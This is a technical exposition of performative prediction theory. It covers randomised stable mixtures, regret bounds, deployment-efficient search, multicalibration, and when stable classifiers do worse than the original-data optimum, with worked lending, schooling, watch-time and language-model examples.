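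## What changes if several classifiers are deployed at random?

An institution that draws its classifier at random from a suitable set can get as close to stability as it likes, however the population responds. Farina and Perdomo proved this for convex losses and a bounded, convex set of permitted parameters. This is a weaker kind of stability, because it holds only on average over the draws.

### Stable mixtures

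Let μ be a probability distribution over the permitted classifiers. The institution draws θ from μ and deploys it, and the population responds with data from D(θ). The stability gap of μ is the most that the institution could save by using one fixed classifier θ′ on all of these data instead:

Gap(μ) = max over θ′ of E[DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, θ′)]

where E is the average over draws of θ from μ. A mixture is stable if its gap is at most 0, and stable up to δ if its gap is at most δ. If μ always picks the same classifier, this is the original definition of stability.

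For a mixture of more than one classifier the condition is weaker, because the rival θ′ has to do well on the pooled data from all the draws, while the mixture uses each classifier only on the data it produced. No classifier in the mixture has to be the best one for its own data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo's follow-up, has an example in which predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome is always two thirds of the prediction. The only stable prediction is 0. Suppose the institution predicts 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. With half the squared error as the loss, its average loss is 1/24. The best fixed prediction for the pooled outcomes is 1/2, which also has a loss of 1/24, so the mixture is exactly stable.

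Yet whenever the institution predicts 1, the outcome is 2/3. It would notice this if it sorted its records by the prediction it had deployed. Farina and Perdomo's claim that a stable mixture leaves the institution no incentive to retrain is true only if the institution pools the data and looks for a single replacement.

### The alternating example

In the alternating example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and under squared loss each has a gap of at least 1/4. Now let the institution predict 1/2 or 1/2 − a with equal probability. The first prediction produces the outcome 0 and the second produces 1, so the average loss is

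½(1/2)² + ½(1/2 + a)² = 1/4 + (a + a²)/2.

Half of the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best fixed prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The gap is then (a + a²)/2, which is about 0.005 at a = 0.01.

The gap can be as small as we like but never zero. An average loss of 1/4 would require predicting 1/2 every time, but then every outcome would be 0, and predicting 0 would give zero loss.

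Randomizing also works for the school that helps pupils whose predicted graduation rate is below 50 percent. There, 60 percent of pupils graduate with help and 40 percent without it. If the school uses predictions of 0.50 and 0.49 equally often, half of a group of similar pupils get help, and 50 percent of the group graduate. The gap is then about 0.001.

### Regret

To find such mixtures in general, Farina and Perdomo use online learning. In each round t, a learner picks a model θ_t and then receives a loss function ℓ_t, which an opponent may have chosen after seeing θ_t. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

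Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ)

where both sums run over the T rounds. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, Regret_T/T, goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

Retraining on only the latest data doesn't have this property. In the alternating example, its loss is 1 in every round, while a fixed prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4. Retraining on all the data so far has the property if the loss is strongly convex. Starting from 0, it predicts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. In the long run, these predictions are a mixture of 1/2 and values just below 1/2 that approach it.

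### Why low regret gives stability

Suppose an online learning algorithm chooses a classifier θ_t in each round. The institution deploys θ_t, observes one case z_t drawn from D(θ_t), and gives the algorithm the loss ℓ(z_t; θ) as a function of θ. Farina and Perdomo proved that the uniform mixture over θ_1, …, θ_T is then stable up to Regret_T/T, on average over the data, where Regret_T is the algorithm's total regret after T rounds. The loss must be bounded and the algorithm deterministic, but the result holds for any distribution map D.

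For the proof, fix a rival θ′ and let

A_t = DPR(θ_t, θ_t) − DPR(θ_t, θ′)
B_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′).

A_t is how much worse θ_t does than the rival on the whole distribution D(θ_t), and B_t is how much worse it does on the one observed case. The rival's advantage over the mixture is the average of A_t, which splits into two terms:

(1/T) Σ A_t = (1/T) Σ (A_t − B_t) + (1/T) Σ B_t.

The last term is at most Regret_T/T, because regret compares the learner with the best fixed model, which does at least as well as θ′.

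The other term is zero on average. Given the first t − 1 rounds, θ_t is fixed and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so the expected value of B_t is A_t. The differences A_t − B_t are therefore martingale differences, meaning that each has an expected value of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Their sum also has an expected value of zero, which completes the proof.

The argument never compares D(θ) with the data that a different classifier would produce, so it works even if the population's response is discontinuous. It requires the regret bound to hold against an opponent who reacts to θ_t, because the population is such an opponent.

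"On average over the data" means averaged over many repetitions of the whole process. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a version that holds with high probability but adds an error of roughly √(d·log T/T), where d is the number of parameters.

Known regret bounds then give the rates. Let M be the largest slope of the loss and Δ the largest distance between two permitted parameter settings.

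| Loss | Algorithm | Gap after T rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1.5MΔ/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Gradient descent, or retraining on all past data | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared or log loss of a linear model | Online Newton step | A multiple of d·log T/T |

For a single prediction between 0 and 1 under squared error, M = 2, Δ = 1 and γ = 2. The strongly convex bound then falls to 0.01 after about 765 rounds, while the bound for general convex losses takes 90,000 rounds. The squared loss of a linear model with several weights has its own row because it isn't strongly convex on any single case, since one case constrains the weights in only one direction.

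In the earlier example where the average outcome is always the prediction plus 1, gradient descent raises the prediction until it hits the cap, and the mixture ends up with nearly all its weight there. So Farina and Perdomo seem to claim too much when they suggest that the theorem explains why common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops.

The same proof works when several institutions shape the data together, as competing navigation apps do with traffic. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, the joint mixture is stable for all of them, up to the largest average regret. An earlier guarantee for retraining required the squares of their influence ratios to add up to less than 1, a condition that is harder to meet with each additional institution. The proof also works when the data depend on the whole history of deployments, but the guarantee then covers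 only the sequence the institution deployed, because drawing from the same classifiers in a new order could produce different data.

### Fewer deployments

For a general convex loss, the regret bound requires a number of deployments proportional to 1/δ² to reach a gap of δ. That is a problem for a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of cases a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* reduces the number to about d·log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors in d, where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and δ = 0.001, this is about 70 deployments instead of a million, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors in d.

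The method builds on a more direct proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which the institution chooses μ, a critic chooses the rival θ′, and the institution pays the critic the average of DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, θ′) over θ drawn from μ. If the critic has to choose first, the institution can deploy θ′ and pay nothing. By Sion's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the game's value if the payment is linear in μ and is continuous and concave in θ′. These conditions hold when the loss is continuous and convex, so the institution can also choose first and keep the payment below any positive δ.

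The algorithm turns this proof into a search:

1. Deploy a classifier θ and estimate g, the average slope of the loss at θ on the resulting data.
2. Discard every rival θ′ with g·(θ′ − θ) > 0. Because the loss is convex, these rivals all do worse than θ on these data.
3. Deploy a classifier from near the middle of the remaining region, and repeat until the region is very small. By then, every permitted rival fails to gain much on the data of at least one deployed classifier.
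4. Compute weights for the deployed classifiers so that no rival gains more than δ on the pooled data. This step requires no further deployments.

In the alternating example, a search by halving would first deploy 1/2. The outcome would be 0, so the search would discard all rivals above 1/2 and deploy 1/4. The outcome would then be 1, so it would discard all rivals below 1/4 and go on to 3/8, 7/16 and so on. The seventh deployment is 1/2 − 1/128, and an equal mixture of it and 1/2 has a gap of about 0.004. The regret bound for retraining on all past data takes more than 2,000 rounds to get that low.

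Each deployment requires collecting a number of cases proportional to 1/δ², or to 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex. It is an open question whether fewer cases in total would be enough.

The number of deployments can't be reduced much further if δ is below a constant divided by d. In that range, every algorithm needs at least a constant multiple of the smaller of 1/δ² and d·log(1/δ) deployments on some problems. The proof turns the task of minimising a convex function f into a performative problem in which deploying θ reveals only the value and slope of f at θ. The mean of any mixture with a gap of δ is then within δ of the minimum of f, so known lower bounds for convex minimisation apply. Even so, finding a mixture takes far fewer deployments than finding a single stable classifier, which can take exponentially many in d when the feedback is strong.

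Without a convex loss, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. Suppose that a prediction θ between 0 and 1 produces the outcome θ, and that the loss is 1 − (θ − y)², which falls as the prediction moves away from the outcome y. Every prediction then has the maximum loss of 1 on its own data. Switching to 0 would lower the loss by θ², and switching to 1 would lower it by (1 − θ)². These two reductions average at least 1/4 for every θ, so for any mixture, at least one of the switches lowers the average loss by 1/4 or more. This loss is artificial, but the theorem doesn't cover the 0-1 loss or neural networks either.

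### Averaging a mixture into one classifier

Averaging the parameters of a stable mixture can produce a classifier that is not stable, even when the feedback is weak. An institution might want to average them because a single classifier is easier to run than a mixture. In the example where the outcome is two thirds of the prediction, the stable mixture of 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.75. Predicting 0.75 produces an outcome of 0.5, so the mean is not stable.

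Averaging does work for mixtures that meet a slightly stronger condition, which Farina and Perdomo call EVI-stability, after expected variational inequalities. It requires

E[g(θ)·(θ − θ′)] ≤ δ for every θ′

where g(θ) is the average slope of the loss at θ on D(θ). For a single classifier, this is the δ-stability of Anagnostides and colleagues. As there, if the loss is convex, the condition implies that the stability gap is at most δ. The converse is false: the mixture of 0 and 1 has a stability gap of zero, but the left-hand side reaches 1/4 at θ′ = 0. The search by cutting finds mixtures that meet the stronger condition, provided it collects enough cases per deployment.

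Now suppose that the loss and the distribution map meet the assumptions behind the influence ratio. Let θ̄ be the mean of the mixture and θ* the best classifier for D(θ̄). Then the stability gap of θ̄ is at most

δ + ½(εβ − γ)·E[‖θ − θ*‖² + ‖θ − θ̄‖²].

The terms with γ come from strong convexity, which makes the mean do better on the data from θ̄ than its members do on average. The terms with εβ account for the error from measuring each member's slope on its own data instead of on D(θ̄). If ρ is at most 1, then εβ is at most γ, so the second part of the bound is zero or negative and the mean is itself stable up to δ.

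This guarantee does not hold for stronger feedback. In the alternating example, the mean of 1/2 and 1/2 − a is slightly below 1/2, so deploying it produces the outcome 1 and a gap of more than 1/4.

### Multicalibration

A year earlier, Perdomo had achieved stability by randomising, for the case where predictions change outcomes but not features. His predictor f draws a prediction p from a distribution that depends on the features x, and the outcome y can depend on x and p in any way.

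A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the cases with a prediction of 0.3 have the outcome 1. Multicalibration requires this within many groups of cases as well. Perdomo writes it with a collection of test functions c(x, p), and requires

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ δ for every c in the collection.

If the only test is the constant 1, the condition requires the average prediction to match the average outcome, which is all that Grunberg and Modigliani proved possible in 1954. Adding more tests makes the condition stricter.

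To find such a predictor, Perdomo runs an online algorithm called K29. For each new case with features x, it looks for a prediction p at which the errors on past cases sum to zero, with each error weighted by how similar that case's features and prediction are to x and p. If there is no such p, it predicts 0 or 1. The final predictor picks one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random for each case. By the same martingale argument as before, its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of past cases n grows.

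Stability follows from calibration by a short calculation. For any rival rule that predicts h,

½(p − y)² − ½(h − y)² = −½(p − h)² − (p − ½)(y − p) + (h − ½)(y − p).

The left-hand side is f's loss minus the rival's loss on one case. The first term on the right is never positive. If the collection of tests includes p − ½ and h(x) − ½, each of the other two terms is at most δ on average. The predictor is therefore stable up to 2δ against every rival whose test is in the collection. The argument does not require the loss to be convex in a rival's parameters, so the rivals can include neural networks, as long as the institution can list them in advance.

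### What stability leaves out

A nearly stable mixture can have close to the highest possible loss. In Perdomo's example there are no features, and the chance that y = 1 is p + 0.01 if the prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. A mixture that predicts 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 the other half is almost perfectly calibrated, and so almost stable, but its average squared loss is about 0.25. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 has a loss of 0.01. In the alternating example, the nearly stable mixture is close to the performative optimum, so the stability gap doesn't distinguish mixtures with near-optimal loss from those with high loss.

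The stability condition for a mixture doesn't involve the original data either. A mixture's risk on that data is the average of R_0(θ) over its members, which can't be lower than R_0(θ_SL).

Randomising also means that people with the same features may be treated differently. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) notes that the law may forbid this. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that even the same person may get different answers on different attempts, which is unfair and also means that someone who keeps trying will eventually benefit from an error. An institution could draw one classifier a year and use it for everyone, but similar people would then fare differently from year to year.

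The members of a mixture differ only slightly, but a threshold can turn that into a large difference in treatment. In the school example, predictions of 0.49 and 0.50 are nearly identical, but only pupils with the lower prediction get help.

### When people respond to the lottery itself

The results above assume that people respond to the classifier that the institution has drawn. This is plausible for pupils, who get help or not depending on the prediction made for them. It is less plausible for loan applicants who must prepare their applications before the draw. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, separate the two cases and study only the one in which people see the drawn classifier first. If people see only the probabilities, earlier work had shown that the institution's average loss may stay above that of the best fixed classifier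 forever. (Their regret judges each fixed classifier by how people would have responded to it, unlike the regret in Farina and Perdomo's theorem.)

In the admission example, applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 10 per unit and gain 2 from being accepted. Suppose the institution draws its cutoff uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps it secret until all scores are in. Raising a score by 0.1 costs 1 and increases the chance of acceptance by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth 1. Nobody gains by raising their score, so everyone submits their original one. The random cutoff misclassifies 5 percent of applicants on average. But a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would make no errors on these scores, so the random cutoff isn't stable.

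Braverman and Garg prove that, with a single feature, whenever a published lottery over classifiers is more accurate than every deterministic classifier, the institution could do even better by switching to another classifier after people have responded. Such a lottery therefore works only if the institution can commit to it, and an institution that retrains on its data will abandon it.

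## Why does a stable classifier do worse on the original data?

A stable classifier is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it, and the best parameters for those data usually differ from the best parameters for the original data. By definition, θ_SL has the lowest risk on the original data, so a stable classifier from the same model class can at best match that risk. If the loss is strongly convex, R_0 has a single minimizer, so a stable classifier matches θ_SL's risk only if the two classifiers are the same.

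The condition about the model class matters when a bank switches from a simple model to a richer one while retraining. Its error on the old data may well fall, but fitting the richer model to the old data would have made that error at least as low.

### Bounds on the gap

Perdomo and colleagues applied the contraction argument to the data from two deployed models, but it works for any two distributions, including D(θ_PS) and D_0. Let w be the earth mover's distance between D(θ_PS) and D_0, and let Δ = θ_PS − θ_SL.

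The argument used the sensitivity ε only to limit how far the data move from one distribution to the other. With w as that limit, it gives

‖θ_PS − θ_SL‖ ≤ (β/γ)w.

This holds for every stable classifier, even if ρ is above 1 and retraining would never find it. In the coin example with b = 0.2, deploying the stable classifier moves each group's repayment rate by 5 percentage points, so w = 0.05. Both β and γ are 2, and the two classifiers are 0.05 apart, the most the bound allows.

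A firm can sometimes put an upper bound on w without knowing its distribution map. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any model it might deploy would cause, measured as a distance. Moving each person from their old data to their new data is one way to turn D_0 into D(θ_PS), so w is at most the firm's power over the original population. A firm with little power therefore has no stable classifier far from θ_SL. In the paper's model of competing firms, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can be enough to reduce this power to zero.

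The distance between the classifiers then limits the excess risk on the original data from both sides:

(γ/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ R_0(θ_PS) − R_0(θ_SL) ≤ (β/2)‖Δ‖².

The lower bound follows from strong convexity, because the slope of R_0 at θ_SL is never negative in the direction of another permitted classifier. The upper bound follows from smoothness if θ_SL is also in the interior of the permitted set, which makes the slope at θ_SL zero. Combined with the distance bound, the upper bound limits the excess risk to β³w²/(2γ²), so halving the shift in the data cuts this limit to a quarter.

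If θ_SL is on the edge of the permitted set, the excess can be larger. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers default in the original data but the bank may not predict less than 20 percent, so θ_SL is 0.2. A stable prediction of 0.3 then has an excess squared error of 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03, three times the 0.01 given by the upper bound.

There is no lower bound in terms of w, because the data can move far without changing the best fit, for example when predictions affect only the spread of the outcomes.

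### When predictions change outcomes

In Hardt's linear model, deploying a predictor h makes the average outcome for a case with features x equal to

s(x) + b·h(x).

Suppose that the average outcome is s(x) when there is no predictor. With squared error and a model class that can represent s, θ_SL corresponds to the predictor s, and the stable predictor is s/(1 − b). The coin is a special case. The excess risk of the stable predictor on the original data is

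(b/(1 − b))² × the average of s².

| Feedback b | Stable predictor | Excess original-data risk, as a multiple of the average of s² | Does retraining converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2s | 1 | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0.67s | 0.11 | Yes |
| 2 | −s | 4 | No |

Predicting zero for every case, which ignores the features, has an excess of exactly 1 on this scale. The stable predictor does no better than this on the original data at b = 0.5, and it does worse for any larger b. Negative feedback is less harmful because it shrinks the stable predictor towards zero, which always keeps the excess below 1.

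At b = 2 the stable predictor reverses the signal. In Hardt's watch-time example, suppose the platform measures watch time relative to some typical value. If people would watch a video for 3 minutes more than that without any predictions, its stable prediction is −3. The platform therefore hides the video, and its watch time comes out at 3 + 2 × (−3) = −3, as predicted. Retraining from s moves away from the stable predictor, producing 3s, 7s, 15s and so on. These predictors rank the videos correctly but exaggerate the differences between them more each round.

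Weak feedback can also change the ranking if it differs between cases. Suppose one video has a signal of 3 and no feedback, and another has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.5. Their stable predictions are 3 and 4, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. Hardt's conclusion that retraining preserves the ranking of cases by their signal requires the feedback to be the same for all of them.

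The same formulas apply to logistic regression if s and h are log-odds instead of averages. A case with an original probability of 73 percent has log-odds of 1. With b = 0.5, its stable log-odds are 2, which is a probability of 88 percent.

### How a penalty can close the gap

Hardt also studies retraining with a penalty on large predictions, so that each round minimises the average of (f − y)² + d·f² for some d ≥ 0. The next predictor is then

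(s + b·h)/(1 + d),

and the fixed point is s/(1 + d − b). Retraining converges to it from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + d.

Setting d = b makes the fixed point s, the optimum on the original data. If feedback is positive, retraining also converges, because b is less than 1 + b. At b = 2, where unpenalised retraining diverges, a penalty of 2 reduces the predictor's distance from s by a third each round. If feedback is negative, d would have to be negative, which rewards large predictions, and retraining would converge only for b above −1/2.

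The penalised predictor is not stable for the ordinary squared error. Deploying s produces an average outcome of (1 + b)s, so the predictions are off by bs on average. The penalty gives up accuracy after deployment to gain accuracy on the original data. Hardt instead uses the penalty to make retraining converge under strong feedback, and then rescales the result to get the stable predictor.

To choose d = b, the institution has to know b, which it can calculate from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, each change in the predictor is b times the previous change. In the opening example, the bank's predictions were 10, 12 and 12.4 percent, so b = 0.4/2 = 0.2. The signal is the second prediction minus b times the first, or 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 percent, which is the original default rate. A bank could therefore recover the original-data optimum even if it had lost its original records.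 The calculation fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, because the bank can't distinguish that change from its own influence.

If the platform only needs to rank videos, it can instead rescale every retrained predictor to a fixed overall size before deploying it. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of s if b is positive and the same for all videos, unless the starting predictor is exactly opposite to s.

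A single penalty cannot fully correct for feedback that differs across features. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which each feature has its own feedback strength, and evaluates the fixed point of retraining on the original distribution. With unlimited data, the best penalty is approximately proportional to the average feedback. The excess risk disappears only if the feedback is the same for every feature and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance.

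Suppose two such features are equally important and have feedback strengths of 0.1 and 0.3. The stable model multiplies their original weights by 1.11 and 1.43, and its excess risk is 9.8 percent of the variance the features originally explained. A penalty of 0.2 changes the multipliers to 0.91 and 1.11 and reduces the excess to 1.0 percent.

With limited data, a stable classifier can do better on the original distribution than one fitted to a small sample from it. Cyffers and colleagues find that when there are more features than samples, feedback that reinforces existing patterns can lower the risk on the original distribution, provided the institution uses the best penalty. This is consistent with the definition of θ_SL, which is the best classifier for the whole original distribution and not the one fitted to a small sample. A larger penalty reduces the effect of noise in the sample but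 also shrinks the true pattern, and reinforcing feedback offsets some of that shrinkage.

### Language models trained on their own output

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, whose output ends up in the text that developers use to train later models. In this case the fixed point is no worse on the original data. Suppose that a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, the next model's word probabilities are

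(1 − λ) × human probabilities + λ × current model's probabilities.

The feedback strength is λ, and the signal is 1 − λ times the human probabilities, so dividing the signal by 1 − λ gives back the human probabilities exactly. In the watch-time example, feedback adds to a signal of fixed size, which inflates the stable predictor. Here, synthetic text replaces human text, which shrinks the signal by the same factor as the feedback inflates it.

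Each round multiplies the model's distance from human text by λ. If 90 percent of the training text is synthetic (λ = 0.9), that distance halves about every seven rounds. The distance still shrinks to zero if the share of human text falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not.

Keeping all the old text makes convergence much slower. If every round adds the same amounts of human and synthetic text to a growing pool, the distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r), where r is the fraction of each addition that is human text. With r = 0.1, the number of rounds must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the distance.

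In Hardt's model, the language model does not change at all without fresh human text. But he cites experiments and theory in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost parts of the original distribution. His calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can cause such losses.

### When people change their features

If people change their features but not their outcomes, a given feature value corresponds to different outcomes than before. Suppose an institution predicts an outcome y from a score x, using a straight line with a slope and an intercept. In the original data, y = x + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. After deployment, everyone raises their score by 0.5 times the slope, and nobody's outcome changes.

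The best line for the original data predicts x. Its slope is 1, so everyone gains 0.5 points, and the best line for the new scores is x − 0.5. This line also has a slope of 1, so people respond the same way, and it is stable.

| Model | Squared error on the original data | Squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Original-data optimum, x | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Stable model, x − 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

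On the data it was fitted to, each model's only error is the unavoidable noise. On the other data, its predictions are also off by 0.5 for everyone, which adds 0.25 to the average squared error. The stable model does worse on the original data because it subtracts half a point that people there had not added.

The slope also falls if some people raise their scores more than others. Suppose the original scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and the increases are unrelated to them. The increases still average 0.5 times the slope, but now have a standard deviation of 0.625 times the slope. The stable slope is 0.8, where the increases have a variance of 0.25 and the new scores have a variance of 1.25. The new scores' covariance with the outcome is still 1, so the best slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The stable intercept is −0.32.

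This model's risk is 0.39 on the original data and 0.45 on its own data, which are noisier. On the original data, it still does worse than the best classifier, which has a risk of 0.25.

Mofakhami and colleagues describe a similar effect in their simulation of credit scoring with a neural network. The simulation uses the resample-if-rejected response, but rejected applicants redraw only the features they can easily change, such as the number of open credit lines. Their income and outcome stay the same. The retraining data therefore pair the same income and outcome with many different numbers of credit lines. They expect the network to learn to rely more on income as a result, but they offer this as an interpretation, not as a measurement of the network's weights.

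If half of all people, chosen at random, replace their value for a feature that is independent of the others, its covariance with the outcome halves while its variance stays the same, so a stable linear model gives it half its original weight. That weight is right for the altered data, but the feature is still fully informative on the original data, where the model loses a quarter of the variance that the feature used to explain.

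### When the mix of people changes

Deployment can also change who applies. If it changes nothing else, and the model class includes a model that predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features, the stable classifier and θ_SL make the same predictions. Hardt proves this for squared error by considering each combination of features separately. The best prediction for applicants with features x is their average outcome. Doubling the number of these applicants doubles their weight in the total loss but doesn't change the best prediction for them.

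This no longer works if the model has to compromise between groups. Suppose that 5 percent of one group and 15 percent of another default, whatever the bank predicts. The groups are the same size in the original data, and the bank has to make a single prediction for everyone, so θ_SL predicts 10 percent. Higher predictions drive away some of the safer applicants. If a prediction of 13 percent leaves a pool that is 80 percent riskier applicants, 13 percent of the pool default, so the prediction is stable. On the original data, its expected squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009 higher than that of θ_SL. A bank that could tell the groups apart would predict 5 and 15 percent both before and after the change, so its stable classifier would have no excess error on the original data.

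Hardt's argument also requires every kind of applicant to remain in the data. If one group stops applying entirely, predictions for that group have no effect on the current risk, so a flexible model can predict anything for it and still be stable. Any error would show up only on the original data or if the group applied again.

### When the institution sees only some outcomes

A bank only learns whether an applicant repays if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce a classifier as far as possible from the right one, even if the population doesn't react.

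In their example, everyone would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and 1 for the other 10 percent. The model is a logistic regression with one weight θ between 0 and B and no intercept, so a positive θ predicts a high chance of repayment for x = 1 and a low one for x = −1. If the bank could see every outcome, it would choose θ = 0, which predicts 50 percent for everyone. That classifier would be both θ_SL and stable, because the data would never change.

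Now suppose the bank starts with any positive θ and lends only to people whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 50 percent. It accepts only applicants with x = 1, and they all repay. The best fit to these cases is θ = B, and the same applicants get loans in the next round, so the model stays there. With B = 3, the model gives the other 90 percent of applicants a 5 percent chance of repaying, and the bank never finds out that this is wrong because it never lends to them. The model's average logarithmic loss over all applicants is 2.75, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

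The example is artificial, since a model with an intercept could have predicted that everyone repays. But it separates two possible causes of the gap, missing outcomes and feedback. The final model has the lowest risk only on the outcomes the bank sees, which is a weaker property than performative stability.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose also using the features of rejected applicants. Their method sets lower and upper limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repayment and trains on a pessimistic loss within those limits. If ρ is below 1, the model eventually stays within about κ/(1 − ρ) of the stable classifier the bank would reach with full information. Here κ is the largest error the method can introduce in one round, and it is smaller when the bank rejects fewer people or the limits are narrower.

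The limits come from similar applicants whom the bank has accepted at some point and from an assumption about how fast the chance of repayment can change with the features. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, the average width of the limits fell to about 0.08 after 400 rounds. The final model was 0.21 away from the full-information stable classifier, closer than any alternative tested, including a model trained only on accepted applicants.

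The bank can't check the assumption from accepted applicants alone, because the assumption is about people it never accepted. Lending to a small random sample of applicants would help test it. The method is meant to find the stable classifier, so it doesn't remove the part of the gap that comes from people's reactions.

### When the original data are the right test

Performance on the original data matters when the model will face people who have not reacted to it, or when the institution wants to know what would happen without it. An archived test set often serves neither purpose. In the example with the raised scores, a team that required every new model to match the old one on archived data would reject the stable model, because its error on that data is 0.50. The team would keep the old model, which has an error of 0.50 in use, although the stable model's error in use would be 0.25.

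The original data are more relevant to a lender entering a market where nobody knows its scoring rule. Applicants may resemble the original population until they learn the rule, and in that case the classifier that does best on the original data is a better choice than the stable one.

Cyffers and colleagues give another reason for testing on the untouched distribution. A model can reduce its own risk by pushing everyone towards the same outcome. With unlimited data, their unpenalised stable model has no excess risk on its own data, so a test there could not show how far it had exaggerated the original pattern. A test on the untouched distribution would show this, which can help an institution notice when retraining is amplifying a bias.

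Systems that warn of danger need the original-data prediction even while they are in use. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, consider a model that alerts staff to people at high risk so that they can prevent a bad outcome. If the staff succeed, the new data show few bad outcomes among the people who triggered alerts. A model retrained on these data predicts that those people are at low risk and stops alerting staff to them. In their simulation, the first model reduced the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%, and they estimate that replacing it with the retrained model would raise the rate again by 47 percentage points.

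Their alternative is the baseline predictor, which gives the risk each person would face without the system. With squared error and a sufficiently flexible model, this is θ_SL. They prove that if an intervention reduces risk to a known level, and staff intervene whenever the predicted risk is above that level, the baseline predictor minimises bad outcomes with as few interventions as possible.

An institution considering withdrawing a model also needs to know what the outcomes would be without it. Boeken and colleagues compare the average outcome with and without the system, which is different from measuring its accuracy. An alarm that prevents the outcomes it predicts will look inaccurate on data collected while it is in use, and switching it off for that reason would bring the bad outcomes back.

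Estimating the baseline while the system is running requires extra data. In a hospital, a doctor who has not seen the prediction could record which treatment she would give, before the treating doctor sees the prediction and decides. The hospital could then use its records to estimate how patients with the same features fare under each treatment, and average these estimates according to how often doctors would choose each treatment without the system. This works if the system affects patients only through their treatment, and if the hospital has measured everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

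The records must also contain similar patients who received each of those treatments. In the simulation, the system triggers an intervention for everyone above the threshold, so nobody at high risk goes untreated after deployment. The baseline estimate for high-risk people therefore depends on extending a curve fitted to people at lower risk.

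## Is a stable classifier a good one to deploy?

Performative risk is a classifier's loss after deployment. If people respond only weakly to the classifier, a stable one usually has almost the lowest performative risk possible. If they respond more strongly, its risk can be the lowest of any available classifier, the highest, or anything in between, and you can't tell which from the data it produces.

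### How far a stable classifier can be from the optimum

With a strongly convex loss, weak feedback keeps every stable classifier close to every performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the parameters, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and L_z is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit.

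For the proof, let d be the distance between θ_PS and θ_PO. The classifier θ_PS is the best one on the data it produces, so by strong convexity the loss of θ_PO on that data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying θ_PO instead moves the data by at most εd, which lowers the loss of θ_PO by at most L_zεd. Since each classifier is now evaluated on the data it produces, and θ_PO has a loss no higher than that of θ_PS, the reduction must be at least as large as the original difference, so L_zεd ≥ (γ/2)d². Dividing by γd/2 gives the theorem.

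The same two steps limit how much lower the optimum's loss can be than the stable classifier's. The difference is at most L_zεd − (γ/2)d², which is at most L_z²ε²/(2γ), so halving ε cuts this last limit to a quarter. In the coin example with b = 0.2, γ is 2 and L_z is 1, so the two classifiers are at most 0.2 apart and their losses differ by at most 0.01. The actual distance is 0.083, and the actual difference in loss is 0.0042.

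### When the stable classifier is the worst choice

The theorem holds for any ε, but with stronger feedback it may not rule anything out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* shows this with the loss

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

and a population whose data are a single point, z = εθ. Substituting for z gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ lie between −1 and 1. The deployed loss is then PR(θ) = −0.25θ², which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0. The best response to data z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from the optimum θ = 1, retraining moves the model to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, converging to the worst point, θ = 0. The deployed loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08, −0.04 and so on towards 0.

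Here L_z is 1, so by the theorem, the optimum is within 1.5 of the stable point. This bound is useless because every permitted model is already within 1 of the stable point, 0. If θ can range from −R to R, the stable point's excess loss is 0.25R², which grows without limit as R increases.

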